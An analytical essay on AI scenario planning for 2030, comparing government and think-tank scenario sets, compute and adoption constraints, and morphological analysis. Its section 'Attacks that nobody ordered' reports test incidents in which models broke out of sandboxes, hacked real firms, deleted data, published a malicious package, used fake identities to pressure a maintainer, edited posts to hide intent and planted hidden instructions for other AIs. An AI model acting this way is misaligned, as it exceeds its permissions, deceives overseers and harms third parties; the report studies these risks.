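Slow Burn and Open Frontier, two of the 2030 scenarios from the Government Office for Science, have the same capability score (1 out of 5) and nearly the same description of what agents can do. In both, agents outperform experts at cybersecurity, but Slow Burn scores 4 for security and Open Frontier scores 2.

In Slow Burn, AI-enabled attacks are common, but defenders mostly keep pace. They use AI to find and fix flaws more effectively, and new software has far fewer of them. In Open Frontier, attackers generally outpace defenders. Agents can run hacking campaigns that last weeks, and hostile states and criminals frequently disrupt critical infrastructure.

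Access to models helps explain the difference between Slow Burn and Open Frontier. Slow Burn scores 3 for access and Open Frontier scores 5, the maximum, because open-weight models there have nearly caught up with closed ones. Businesses in Open Frontier also give their agents more freedom, so an attacker who hijacks an agent can do more with it. Cuts in investment can't explain the difference, because they hold back safety research in both scenarios.

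The office does not say how long patching takes in either scenario, or how many months open models lag behind, so a department that wants to test a security policy has to supply these figures. It might assume that in Slow Burn most organisations install patches within two weeks and open models are a year behind, while in Open Frontier patches take three months and open models are two months behind.

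The evidence from 2026 is mixed but looks somewhat closer to Open Frontier. The low share of exploited flaws fits Slow Burn. But the backlog of repairs is large, and open models are only four to seven months behind, compared with about 18 months in Transformation Economy, another of the office's scenarios. Faster checking and automatic installation of patches, and longer restrictions on the strongest models, would move the world towards Slow Burn. The release of an open-weight model as capable as Astra would move it towards Open Frontier, and nobody could undo the release.

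Open models also help defenders, since a small firm can use one to check its own code without applying for access. This helps most when finding flaws is harder than fixing them. In 2026 fixing them was harder, so another easy way to find flaws would probably help attackers more than defenders.

Even a halt in AI progress would not solve this problem. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, reports on a Canadian government workshop whose "AI Stall" scenario keeps AI at about its current level. The paper still lists misuse among the scenario's risks and stronger cyber defences among the responses.

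### Attacks that nobody ordered

Open Frontier also includes attacks with no human attacker, in which operators lose control of agents that then gather resources and evade shutdown. Several tests in 2026 led to much smaller incidents of this kind. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Anthropic searched its own records and eventually found four incidents. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) reported similar cases at Meta and Google.

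In each of Anthropic's four cases, a Claude model had to retrieve a secret from a target machine as an exercise. The model was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

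In July Anthropic described these incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning kept referring to the internet as a simulation. After a longer investigation, it revised that view and now attributes the behaviour to recklessness in pursuing the task and to biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to conceal the behaviour, but it could not identify a single cause in training. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

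AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in July 2026. In ten of them, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so a mistaken belief about being offline can't explain these actions. Nine of the ten were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, or about one in five, and the other was among the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used several fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless.

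AISI had switched off the developers' filters against misuse, and some instructions wrongly implied that the exercise had no legitimate solution, so the one-in-five rate is not an estimate for ordinary use. But agents also behaved this way in some runs where the instructions were correct.

Agents can become better at hacking without becoming more reckless. In *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, Kovacs (2026) reports that Anthropic's November model is better at finding software flaws than its predecessor but breaks out of test environments less often. A scenario therefore needs separate assumptions about what agents can do and how reliably they stay within their instructions.

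### Accounts, money and people

Much of what Mythos 5 did in the PyPI incident was try to get around ordinary identity checks, rather than hack in the usual sense. It needed an account to publish the package, an email address to open the account, a phone number to register the email address, and money to get the phone number. The model tried to use payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency, without success. These checks held it up at several points, but it got past them when it found a free, disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked.

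The same abilities make agents useful. A purchasing agent has to pay suppliers, and a programming agent may have to rent servers, so a scenario can't simply assume that businesses will forbid such things. It should specify what agents can obtain without a person's approval, in whose name, and whether anybody can trace and cancel it afterwards. Accounts can outlast the agent that opened them. In AISI's tests, one agent left public messages explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the first alert, but still had to work with GitHub, where this happened, to remove what the agents had left behind.

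An agent that can contact people can get around technical defences by asking somebody to let it in. It can write to thousands of people for very little money, and it needs only one of them to be careless. But people were also the main reason the AISI incident did no known harm. A maintainer refused the malicious code, and a suspicious member of the public opened it only inside a secure, isolated environment. AISI warns that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided.

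Agents will increasingly receive such messages too. One of AISI's agents planted hidden instructions where it reasoned that other AI systems might read and follow them. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks of this type in its internal tests, up from 96.23% for the previous model. But if each attempt has an independent 0.21% chance of working, an attacker who tries 1,000 times has about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. The damage would depend on what the agent can spend, send or delete without a person's approval.

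## What could slow progress or limit its effects

AI could change the world less by 2030 than the trends suggest, for either of two reasons. Agents may stop improving so quickly, because companies run short of chips, electricity, data or money, or because training fails to teach the skills that agents still lack. Or agents may keep improving while hospitals, banks and courts take many years to change how they work. In the first case nobody would have superhuman agents, but in the second, criminals and hostile states may be using them long before these institutions do.

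### Chips, electricity, data and money

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, extends recent trends to the end of the decade unless there is an obvious reason for them to stop. The computing power used to train the largest models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Five more years at the lower rate would multiply it by about 1,000. Such a training run would need chips costing around $200 billion and gigawatts of electricity, nearly as much as a large city uses. Epoch AI considers each input and finds no compelling reason for growth to stop before 2030.

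The supply of chips could limit the growth of training runs. By Epoch AI's figures, the total computing power of the world's leading AI chips grows only 2.3-fold a year. Epoch AI is not worried, because a frontier training run occupied only about 2.5% of those chips. But if the computing power used for a training run grows fourfold a year, that share reaches about 40% after five years, and with fivefold growth it passes 100%. Companies could train for longer instead of using more chips, but a run that lasts two years produces a model based on two-year-old ideas. A scenario that reaches well past 2030 should therefore let training growth slow towards the growth of the chip supply, or explain where the extra chip factories come from.

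The memory shortage of 2026 suggests what such a limit looks like. According to IDC estimates reported in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (Android Authority, 2026), supply agreements and locked-in AI orders now take about half of the available memory capacity. IDC, a market researcher, expects the average smartphone to cost about 29% more in 2026 and shipments of phones and PCs to fall by about 14%. So far, AI companies seem to be still getting memory by outbidding phone makers. They can't do this for long, because taking the other half as well would only double their supply, which is less than one year's growth at 2.3-fold a year.

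Electricity supply is more of a local constraint than a global one. Epoch AI expects AI data centres to use between 1% and a little over 2% of the world's electricity by 2030, but a single site may need as much as a city. Companies can partly get around this by spreading one training run over several sites.

Data may be harder to supply, because training datasets have grown 2.7-fold a year and good human-written text is running short. Epoch AI expects companies to fill the gap with images, video and synthetic data, which models generate themselves. Synthetic data is less useful for work where a program can't throw out the wrong answers, as it can in mathematics.

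Slower sales growth could limit how much AI companies spend on computing clusters. Epoch AI projects that AI companies' revenue will keep tripling every year. A company that earns $10 billion a year and triples its revenue annually for four years would then earn $810 billion a year, and could afford a $200 billion cluster. If its revenue only doubled each year, it would earn $160 billion, less than the cluster costs.

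More than a year on, the computing budgets of OpenAI and Anthropic are still growing several-fold each year, and Newsroom America notes that Anthropic has also had a "blockbuster IPO". Companies rarely publish the size of their training runs, so spending is the closest available check on the thousandfold projection.

Another expected slowdown has not yet appeared. Much recent progress came from training models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. At first this used a small share of the computing power available for training, so companies could expand it much faster than their supply of chips. Hobbs and colleagues, using information up to October 2025, expected this kind of training to grow more slowly by 2026 as it approached the total available. But the time horizons that METR measures were still doubling every 3.6 months in November 2026. The slowdown may be late, or better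 algorithms may have made up for it.

### How much a funding crash would slow things down

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple estimate of the growth in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for how well the software uses it. The estimate multiplies three yearly growth rates: 1.5 for computing power per dollar, 2.5 for spending on chips and 3 for the efficiency of algorithms. Effective compute therefore grows about 11-fold a year, or 4.5-fold if spending stops growing. If each noticeable step in ability takes ten times as much effective compute as the last, the steps would come every 18 months without spending growth, instead of every 11.

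A fall in investment would therefore not be enough to stop progress. Algorithms would also have to stop improving, which could happen because researchers need chips to find better ones. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks a shortage of chips for experiments has not held Anthropic back yet but could do so later.

Extra computing power might stop producing better models. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the link between computing power and model performance is a pattern in past data, and that theory does not guarantee it will keep giving useful improvements. Some experts think models work mainly by memorising and blending their training data, which would limit what they can do. That view has become harder to hold since agents began solving famous open problems.

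Even if the best agents stop improving, the existing ones become much cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed job would fall at least fourfold a year even if investment stopped growing. The Navier–Stokes proof used about $6.5 million of tokens at public prices. At that rate, the same effort would cost about $1,600 after six years and $6 after ten. A "stall" scenario for 2036 is therefore incoherent if agents have the skills of 2026 but hardly anyone can afford 10,000 of them.

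### Work that no program can mark

To train a model in mathematics, a company can let it attempt a problem a thousand times, have a program mark the attempts, and adjust the model so that the successful approaches become more likely. This method doesn't suit choosing a research direction, because the feedback is slow and a success may just be luck. People can grade the model's choices instead, but this is slow and expensive, and the model may learn to write what graders like to read. So a company's agents could get much better at proving theorems while hardly improving at choosing research directions.

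In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues asked models to design new AI evaluations, which METR's staff then scored. According to Newsroom America, the staff found none of the designs useful. In another test, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The models did improve at the design task. Every model had been "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, but Claude Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar". Even so, no design was useful, presumably because the bar is lower than what METR would need to adopt one. Faisal describes this as the difference between promising and usable.

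Two tests are too few to support a strong conclusion either way. An outside expert who didn't know METR's plans might also struggle to design something its staff would want. Matt Putz, one of the researchers, told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". There is no doubling time for judgement, so a scenario writer who needs one has to assume one.

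The usual reply is that gaps like this have closed before. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* cited proving a substantial new theorem without help as an example of a task on which bigger models had improved little. About a year later, OpenAI's agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. This is a good reason to distrust lists of things AI can't do. It is weaker evidence that AI's judgement will improve, because computers can check proofs, and trial-and-error training works best on tasks that can be checked this way. The improvement on METR's design task is more relevant, as is Anthropic's finding that newer models suggest better next steps when a researcher has taken a wrong turn.

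In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) proposes a more direct remedy, in which a company pays enough people to record themselves doing a job and then trains on the recordings. This would probably work for a receptionist's job, but it looks less promising for picking research projects, because few people are consistently good at that and it takes years to find out who they are. AI judgement will probably keep improving, but nothing published so far shows whether it is two years behind or ten.

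### "AI as normal technology"

Even if the judgement gap closes and the chips arrive, many economists and computer scientists would still expect the effects to be slow. Their best-known text is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They count even transformative technologies such as electricity and the internet as "normal". They object to treating AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent.

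The argument draws on research into how innovations spread. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, separates invention, such as discovering the principles of electromagnetism, from the innovation that turns it into products. People then have to adopt the products, and organisations have to change to benefit from them. Factory owners, for example, gained little by replacing a steam engine with one big electric motor. The large gains came decades later, when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to go through the same stages, at a speed that depends on people and organisations.

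The argument that AI is a normal technology is about what happens after invention, so it does not imply that models will be weak. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned that readers who adopted their view because GPT-5 disappointed them might have misunderstood it. For the same reason, GPT-6 Astra's successes do not refute their view.

Their latest statements are more conditional than those of many of their supporters. In his July 2026 keynote to a machine-learning conference, Narayanan called the framework correct "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for instance through AI that improves itself. He takes that possibility seriously, but says no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organisation to study the bottlenecks between AI's capabilities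 and their effects (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026). They want evidence on self-improvement as well as adoption, and think institutions need serious reform.

### From an able agent to a changed workplace

The reliability of AI agents can improve for years with little effect on jobs, then have a large effect quite suddenly when employers stop checking all the agents' work. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 mortgage applications a day and an agent handles 99% of them correctly. The bank doesn't know which ten are wrong, so its clerks check all 1,000. If a clerk needs an hour to process an application and ten minutes to check the agent's work, the bank still needs a sixth of its clerks. An agent that gets 99.9% right makes only one mistake a day, but it saves no more labour as long as the clerks check everything. The bank saves the remaining labour only when it is confident enough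 to stop checking.

How soon a bank stops checking an AI agent's decisions depends on who pays for the mistakes. The bank probably can't shift liability for a wrongful refusal to the company that made the agent. It could buy insurance, but an insurer with no record of past claims will either charge a lot or require that someone keep checking the decisions.

Reorganisation takes longer still. If a mortgage takes 30 days to arrange and the bank's own paperwork accounts for two of them, an agent that does the paperwork instantly only cuts the total to 28, because the rest of the time goes to waiting for surveyors, solicitors and sellers. To shorten those waits, other firms have to change too, and they may have no reason to hurry.

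Regulators can add a fixed delay that no agent can shorten. The clearest case is medicine, where Epoch AI expects that every drug approved through clinical trials by 2030 is already in development. If so, even a brilliant AI chemist could not get a new drug approved by then under current rules. Regulators can also ban a use of AI outright. Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the two largest American school districts, New York City and Los Angeles, announced bans on student use of generative AI. New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's covers all students.

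Customers and staff can also refuse to use AI. In a study of 18 Tennessee middle schools, *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) found that Khan Academy's exercises produced similarly small gains with or without an AI tutor. Students seldom used the tutor. Refusal can also become political. Narayanan thinks the backlash against AI will grow if AI researchers simply accept that machines will do much of their work instead of setting boundaries.

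### Who can skip the queue

According to theahura, the whole dispute depends on whether AI will cover the full range of human ability, including managing other AIs. An agent that good would not have to wait for the bank to reorganise. It could redesign the process, write the documents for the regulator and deal with the surveyor. This is a serious objection because several of the obstacles would become tasks for agents. But theahura goes too far in calling it "almost tautological" that no human jobs would then be left. Even an agent with every human ability can't vote for a change in the law or go to prison for fraud, and some customers will pay for a human to do the work.

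The opposite view, which Kapoor and colleagues call technological determinism, is that superintelligence would remove the bottlenecks by itself. Some heads of AI companies predict that a century of progress will fit into a few years, and their predictions depend on this view. Nobody has tested it, because no agent so far has been capable enough.

A more practical objection is that the obstacles delay some groups less than others. A new online lender has no old departments to reorganise. Criminals ignore liability and regulation. AI companies can use their own agents as soon as the agents work, which is how Claude came to write most of Anthropic's code within about a year. If AI research accelerates sharply, the acceleration will happen inside a few firms that face hardly any of the delays a hospital faces. Narayanan allows for this with his "unless and until", but it means that slow adoption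 in the wider economy is not evidence against a take-off.

### What the 2026 figures can show

American productivity shows no surge. *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) reports that output per hour in the third quarter of 2026 was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. That growth is at the low end of the range for the past two years. The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the quarter, partly because businesses were investing in the AI build-out, according to Axios' *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). Building data centres adds to output whether or not the agents they run make offices more productive.

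Even a real effect on productivity may not be visible yet. Suppose a third of all working hours go into computer-based tasks, agents can do 60% of those tasks, a fifth of employers use them for this, and they halve the time the tasks take. That would save 0.33 × 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 2% of all working hours. Spread over three years, the gain is about 0.7 percentage points a year, which normal fluctuations in productivity could easily hide, and these assumptions describe quite rapid adoption. Firms also spend hours reorganising before they see any benefit, which lowers measured productivity at first.

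Call centres should show an effect sooner, because the work is all speech and text and managers measure it closely. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (Revelio Labs, 2026) reports that worldwide employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of chatbots. But in the Philippines, contact centres and similar firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to industry association figures cited in *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (The Straits Times, 2026).

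A 5.3% fall in employment over almost three years is slow, and fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account better than it fits sudden replacement. But comparing employment with its peak may understate the change. If employment would otherwise have grown by 3% a year, it is now about 13% below where it would have been. The figures also aren't proof that chatbots caused the fall, since companies cut customer service for other reasons too.

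The number of people using AI is a poor guide to how soon employers will hand over whole jobs to it. Google's Gemini app has more than a billion monthly users, and anyone can start using it in a minute. Before the midterm elections, 21% of American adults said they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue (AP-NORC, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). None of these people had to rewrite a contract or retrain a department first, as an employer may have to.

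All of these figures are too old to capture much of the latest agents' effect. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, the last month of the quarter that the productivity figures cover, and a large company may need more than a month just to approve a new supplier. The figures do limit how much the chatbots and early agents of 2023 to 2025 could have affected the economy, but they can't show what an agent that finishes a week's programming will do once firms have had two years to adapt to it. Scenario writers would learn more, and sooner, from data on the first firms to use such agents heavily than from national averages.

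### What a scenario writer should vary

A single setting for "fast" or "slow" AI hides most of this, so the table separates four assumptions. The growth rates in the first row come from the calculation by Genewein and colleagues, and the other values are illustrative.

| Assumption | Slower | Faster |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in effective compute | 4.5-fold a year, with flat spending | 11-fold a year |
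| Judgement compared with checkable work | ten years behind | two years behind |
| Human checking | every result | one result in fifty |
| Time from an able agent to wide use | ten years | one year |

The last two rows need different values for different users. A scenario for 2030 might give software firms and criminals one year, banks four, and hospitals and courts ten. A planner can combine very fast progress inside AI companies with very slow change in hospitals, and probably should, because so much of the 2026 evidence fits that combination. This is possible even though Narayanan and Kapoor think it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and AI 2027, and the two may well be incompatible as accounts of how the world works.

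A scenario writer also has to decide how a delay ends. Suppose agents become able to take over another 10% of a tax office's work each year from 2027, but the law requires officials to do all of it until 2030. If Parliament then lifts the rule, 30% of the work can go to agents in a single year. Staff who might have retrained gradually would have to retrain all at once, with no sign of the change in the previous three years' employment figures.

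## Combining uncertainties into a set of scenarios

Giving each of four assumptions a slower and a faster value produces 16 possible scenarios, and a fifth assumption raises that to 32. That is more than a minister will read, and many of the scenarios would make no sense because the assumptions affect each other. In 2023, the Government Office for Science (GO-Science) dealt with this by listing every combination, removing the inconsistent ones and choosing a few from the rest. It revised the resulting set in 2026.

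### From 27 uncertainties to five scenarios

GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) describes the first round, to which more than 70 experts contributed. The office began with 27 uncertainties, such as whether developers would run short of computing power and how the public would feel about AI. It grouped these into five critical uncertainties, which are factors that greatly affect the outcome and whose course is unknown. The five were how capable AI becomes, who owns and has access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate.

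GO-Science then described two extreme but plausible outcomes for each factor in 2030. For capability, these were AI that only responds to requests, under human oversight, and an early AGI that sets its own goals and improves itself. Two outcomes for each of five factors give 2⁵ = 32 combinations. GO-Science admitted that allowing only two outcomes was unrealistic, and it restored the detail in the final narratives.

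Next, the office compared each outcome with every outcome of the other four factors and removed combinations that were particularly implausible or incoherent. Experts voted on the remaining thirteen, and their votes helped the office choose five that were diverse and interesting enough.

Rejecting a few pairs of outcomes can remove much of the grid. Five factors with two outcomes each give 40 pairs, and each pair appears in eight of the 32 combinations. Rejecting just four pairs can cut the 32 combinations to 13. Anyone checking a set of scenarios should therefore ask for the list of rejected pairs before reading the scenarios.

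### Three factors and eight combinations

Analysts can combine uncertainties into scenarios using general morphological analysis. They pick the most important factors, list a few values for each, and work out which combinations could exist. Fritz Zwicky developed the technique at the California Institute of Technology in the late 1940s, according to *Applications of General Morphological Analysis* (Álvarez and Ritchey, 2015), and people have since used it for work ranging from engineering design to creative writing.

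Suppose a planner wants scenarios about agents in 2030 and picks three factors. The longest task an agent can complete is either a day's work or a month's. Agents either keep nothing they learn on the job, or the developer shares what each copy learns with all the others. The agents run either on the developer's servers or on private computers with no connection to the developer.

| Longest task | Learning | Where agents run | Possible? |
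|---|---|---|---|
| A day | None | Developer's servers | Yes |
| A day | None | Private computers | Yes |
| A day | Shared | Developer's servers | Yes |
| A day | Shared | Private computers | No, private copies cannot share |
| A month | None | Developer's servers | No, the agent forgets too much |
| A month | None | Private computers | No, the agent forgets too much |
| A month | Shared | Developer's servers | Yes |
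| A month | Shared | Private computers | No, private copies cannot share |

Only two pairs are incompatible, but excluding them removes half the grid. Private copies have no connection to the developer, so they can't share what they learn with it. An agent that retains nothing would have forgotten by the third week of a project what it learned in the first.

*General Morphological Analysis* (Ritchey, 2022) distinguishes three kinds of reason for rejecting a pair. The clash between shared learning and private computers is a logical contradiction. The clash between month-long tasks and no learning is an empirical judgement, which might prove wrong if someone found a clever way to split up projects. Analysts can also reject a pair on normative grounds, because they consider it undesirable, but they should do this carefully and state clearly that they have done it.

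Empirical judgements can go out of date. *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling* (Ritchey, 2015) gives the example of a disaster-planning study in Japan that ruled out preventing earthquakes because nobody can do that yet. Much of what people say AI agents cannot do could go out of date in the same way.

In the table, every agent that can do a month's work runs on the developer's servers, but only because the list of values has a gap. It leaves out the possibility that a private copy could learn from its own work without sharing anything. A planner who missed this gap might conclude that criminals will have no private copies of such agents. Adding "each copy learns for itself" gives 12 combinations, of which eight are possible. In one of them, anybody can run a private agent that can do a month's work.

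Analysts can also reject too many combinations. Ritchey warns that when two factors affect each other only through a third, treating them as directly linked as well can rule out combinations that are possible.

Checking pairs saves a lot of work on large grids. Nine factors with four values each give 262,144 combinations but only 576 pairs. The 2023 grid had just 32 combinations, so checking pairs would have saved nothing, and a team could have read through them all in an afternoon.

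### The 2026 revision

For the new set, the Government Office for Science kept the five factors nearly unchanged but added a sixth by separating labour displacement from adoption, since many people can use AI without many losing their jobs to it. The office scored each factor from 1 to 5. Four of the new scenarios are reworked versions of older ones, and Augmented Growth is new.

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Cooperation |
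|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The scores are relative to the range that the office considers plausible for 2030. A 1 for capability still means systems substantially better than those of mid-2026, and a 5 for security still allows some malicious use. The scores contain at least one error, since an annex gives Slow Burn a 2 for access.

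The five scenarios follow three capability trajectories. Progress slows in Slow Burn and Open Frontier, continues in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, and accelerates sharply in Take-Off.

| | Progress slows | Progress continues | Progress takes off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of task | Days of expert work, in fields where a computer can check results | A month or longer | Any length |
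| Learning | Basic learning in use, but poor at retaining new skills | Learns from stored knowledge and fairly regular automated retraining | Learns continuously |
| Coding and hacking | Better than experts, writes nearly all code | Far better than experts, writes all code | Substantial advantage over people |
| Autonomy | Needs human intervention from time to time | Works alone once people set the direction | Human-like, with agents coordinating beyond direct human oversight |
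| AI research | Speeds it up | Automates much of it, with diminishing returns | Automates it, which triggers rapid self-improvement |

Even on the slowest trajectory, agents outperform experts at software engineering and write nearly all code. An education ministry testing a plan to train more programmers will therefore find no scenario in which people still write most programs by hand. The slowest trajectory differs from the others mainly in open-ended work, where skilled people remain better than agents at setting goals, negotiating and making sensitive decisions.

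### Similar agents, different economies

The Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios have almost the same agents but very different economies. In Augmented Growth, unemployment is stable and real wages grow as fast as they did in the 2000s. In Transformation Economy, unemployment reaches recession levels, and only half of the workers AI replaces find new work.

In Augmented Growth, workers are protected because the law and social expectations keep people involved in most tasks, and because there is not enough computing power to automate everything. In Transformation Economy, new companies built around AI put so much pressure on other companies that many of them accept the legal risk of letting agents work alone.

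The best argument for combining factors is that a ranking of AI systems by ability would leave all this out. But the two scenarios differ on five of the six scores, so comparing them cannot show which factor matters most. An employment ministry that wanted to know whether compulsory human sign-off protects jobs would need a version of Transformation Economy that changed only that rule.

The six scores also leave out some assumptions that affect the outcome, such as what the owners of AI do with their money. In both Take-Off and Transformation Economy, only half of the displaced workers find new jobs. But growth falls in Transformation Economy, while in Take-Off it is as fast as in the post-war boom, partly because the rich spend heavily on luxuries and investment booms.

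### The OECD's nine abilities

Hobbs and colleagues leave out jobs and geopolitics as separate factors and describe capability in much more detail. In their four scenarios for 2030, AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Each has a historical parallel. Passenger aircraft stopped getting faster around 1960, at about 500 knots, and the discovery of antibiotics slowed after the 1960s. The power of computer chips kept doubling steadily, and the cost of DNA sequencing fell faster than exponentially.

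The OECD scores AI on nine abilities, with 5 meaning roughly human level.

| Ability | Late 2024, and if progress stalls | Progress slows | Progress continues | Progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Judging its own reasoning | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
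| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Nine abilities with five levels each give nearly two million combinations. To avoid considering them all, the OECD assumes that the abilities keep improving at roughly their current relative rates. For each scenario, it then writes two variants in which they don't. In "Simple AI Agents", progress stalls overall, but agents get better at judging their own reasoning and so become reliable enough for simple computer tasks. In "Socially-Limited AI", progress slows and agents remain poor at dealing with several people at once. In "Forgetful AI", progress continues but memory lags behind.

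These variants are more useful than whole scenarios for finding out what a policy depends on, because only a few scores change. If a plan for automating tax advice works in the main scenario but fails with socially limited agents, the planner knows that it depends on the agents' social skills. "Digital-Only AI", where robots and vision fall behind, would hardly affect this plan.

The scale is less useful for superhuman agents because it stops at human level. In the accelerating scenario, AI outclasses experts in almost all forms of reasoning but still scores 5. A variant called "Superintelligence" has seven scores of "more than 5", which could mean an agent is slightly better than the best lawyer or vastly better. For these agents, a planner needs other measures, such as speed, cost and length of task.

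### Stories that branch, and stories of daily life

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, used morphological analysis to write year-by-year scenarios. CFG started with 25 factors and cut them to nine, partly by leaving out those that mostly follow from others, such as job losses, which depend largely on how autonomous AI is. Each of the nine is a yes-or-no question with a definition, such as whether agents can make AI research at least three times as fast. That gives 512 combinations. CFG rejected some, grouped the rest into about ten stories, and revised the stories using comments from 20 experts.

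The result, CFG's *The future of AI*, published in July 2025, has five scenarios with two endings each. In the Plateau scenario, AI developers run short of good training data, and in 2027 the leading company gambles on a training run with five times more computing power than any public model has used. In one ending, the new model is only slightly better, investors pull out, and society gets time to adapt to cheap, useful tools. In the other, the model succeeds and a rival releases the weights of a similar one. Within months somebody removes its safeguards, and ransomware spreads through small firms and local governments. The outcome of a single training run could therefore lead to two very different policy problems.

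CFG also quantified its scenarios, and the range is surprisingly narrow. The computing power used for the largest training run initially grows 2.5-fold a year in Plateau and 3.5-fold in the fastest scenario. Both rates are below the four- to fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI has measured since 2010.

In February 2026, Policy Horizons Canada, the Canadian government's foresight unit, published *Foresight on AI*. The report condenses 20 earlier findings into four scenarios of everyday life, with comics and invented documents set around 2035. In these scenarios, a school tells a mother that her son fidgets 32.7% more than his classmates. A father asks his agent to find a pizza coupon, and the agent hands over the family's biometric data in exchange. An automated system marks a tenant down for her brother's late visits, and she cannot find out why landlords keep rejecting her.

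These stories show better than the other sets how an agent can follow its instructions and still do something its owner would never have agreed to, but they can't be used to estimate unemployment or electricity demand. The agent in the pizza story doesn't need to be superhuman; it only needs permission to make deals. CFG deliberately left out most day-to-day disruption, so a consumer protection official would probably learn more from the Canadian scenarios.

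### Leaving out one's own government

GO-Science leaves new British policy out of its scenarios so that officials can use them to test that policy. If a scenario already included a successful law against AI-enabled fraud, a department could not tell what its own proposal would add. This is partly why the 2023 scenarios all described difficult futures. Most of the experts thought a good outcome would require government action, so GO-Science excluded largely favourable futures. It also said government inaction until 2030 was implausible.

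This rule is hard to follow strictly. In Augmented Growth, Britain's allies agree on shared safety standards. The Government Office for Science names the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, of which Britain is a member, among those allies. AI has also transformed public services, which British ministers largely run. A department that used this scenario to test a proposal for such standards would be testing something that had already partly happened. The department would do better to list the British actions in each scenario and remove those that overlap with its proposal.

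### Three combinations that disappeared

None of the 2026 scenarios combines high capability with low adoption. The office generally assumes that better AI leads to more use, because reliable systems are useful for more things and people trust them more. It accepts that law, culture or limited access could break this link. Since capability affects adoption through trust and permission, the assumption is close to the mistake Ritchey warns against, treating an indirect connection as a direct one.

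The 2023 set did include such a future. GO-Science's "Unpredictable Advanced AI" scored 5 for capability, 2 for use, and 5 for access because the most advanced models were open. Another scenario, "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge", scored 5 for capability and 4 for safety. In 2026 GO-Science merged the two into Take-Off, which scores 2 for access, 1 for security and 4 for adoption.

The merger made the set tidier, but it removed three useful tests. No scenario now describes AI companies moving very fast while hospitals and courts hardly change, though the evidence from 2026 suggests this may happen. A police force cannot test its plans against criminals who run private copies of the most capable agents. A finance ministry cannot test how very capable, obedient agents would affect tax revenue without also assuming that the leading AI system is secretly resisting human control.

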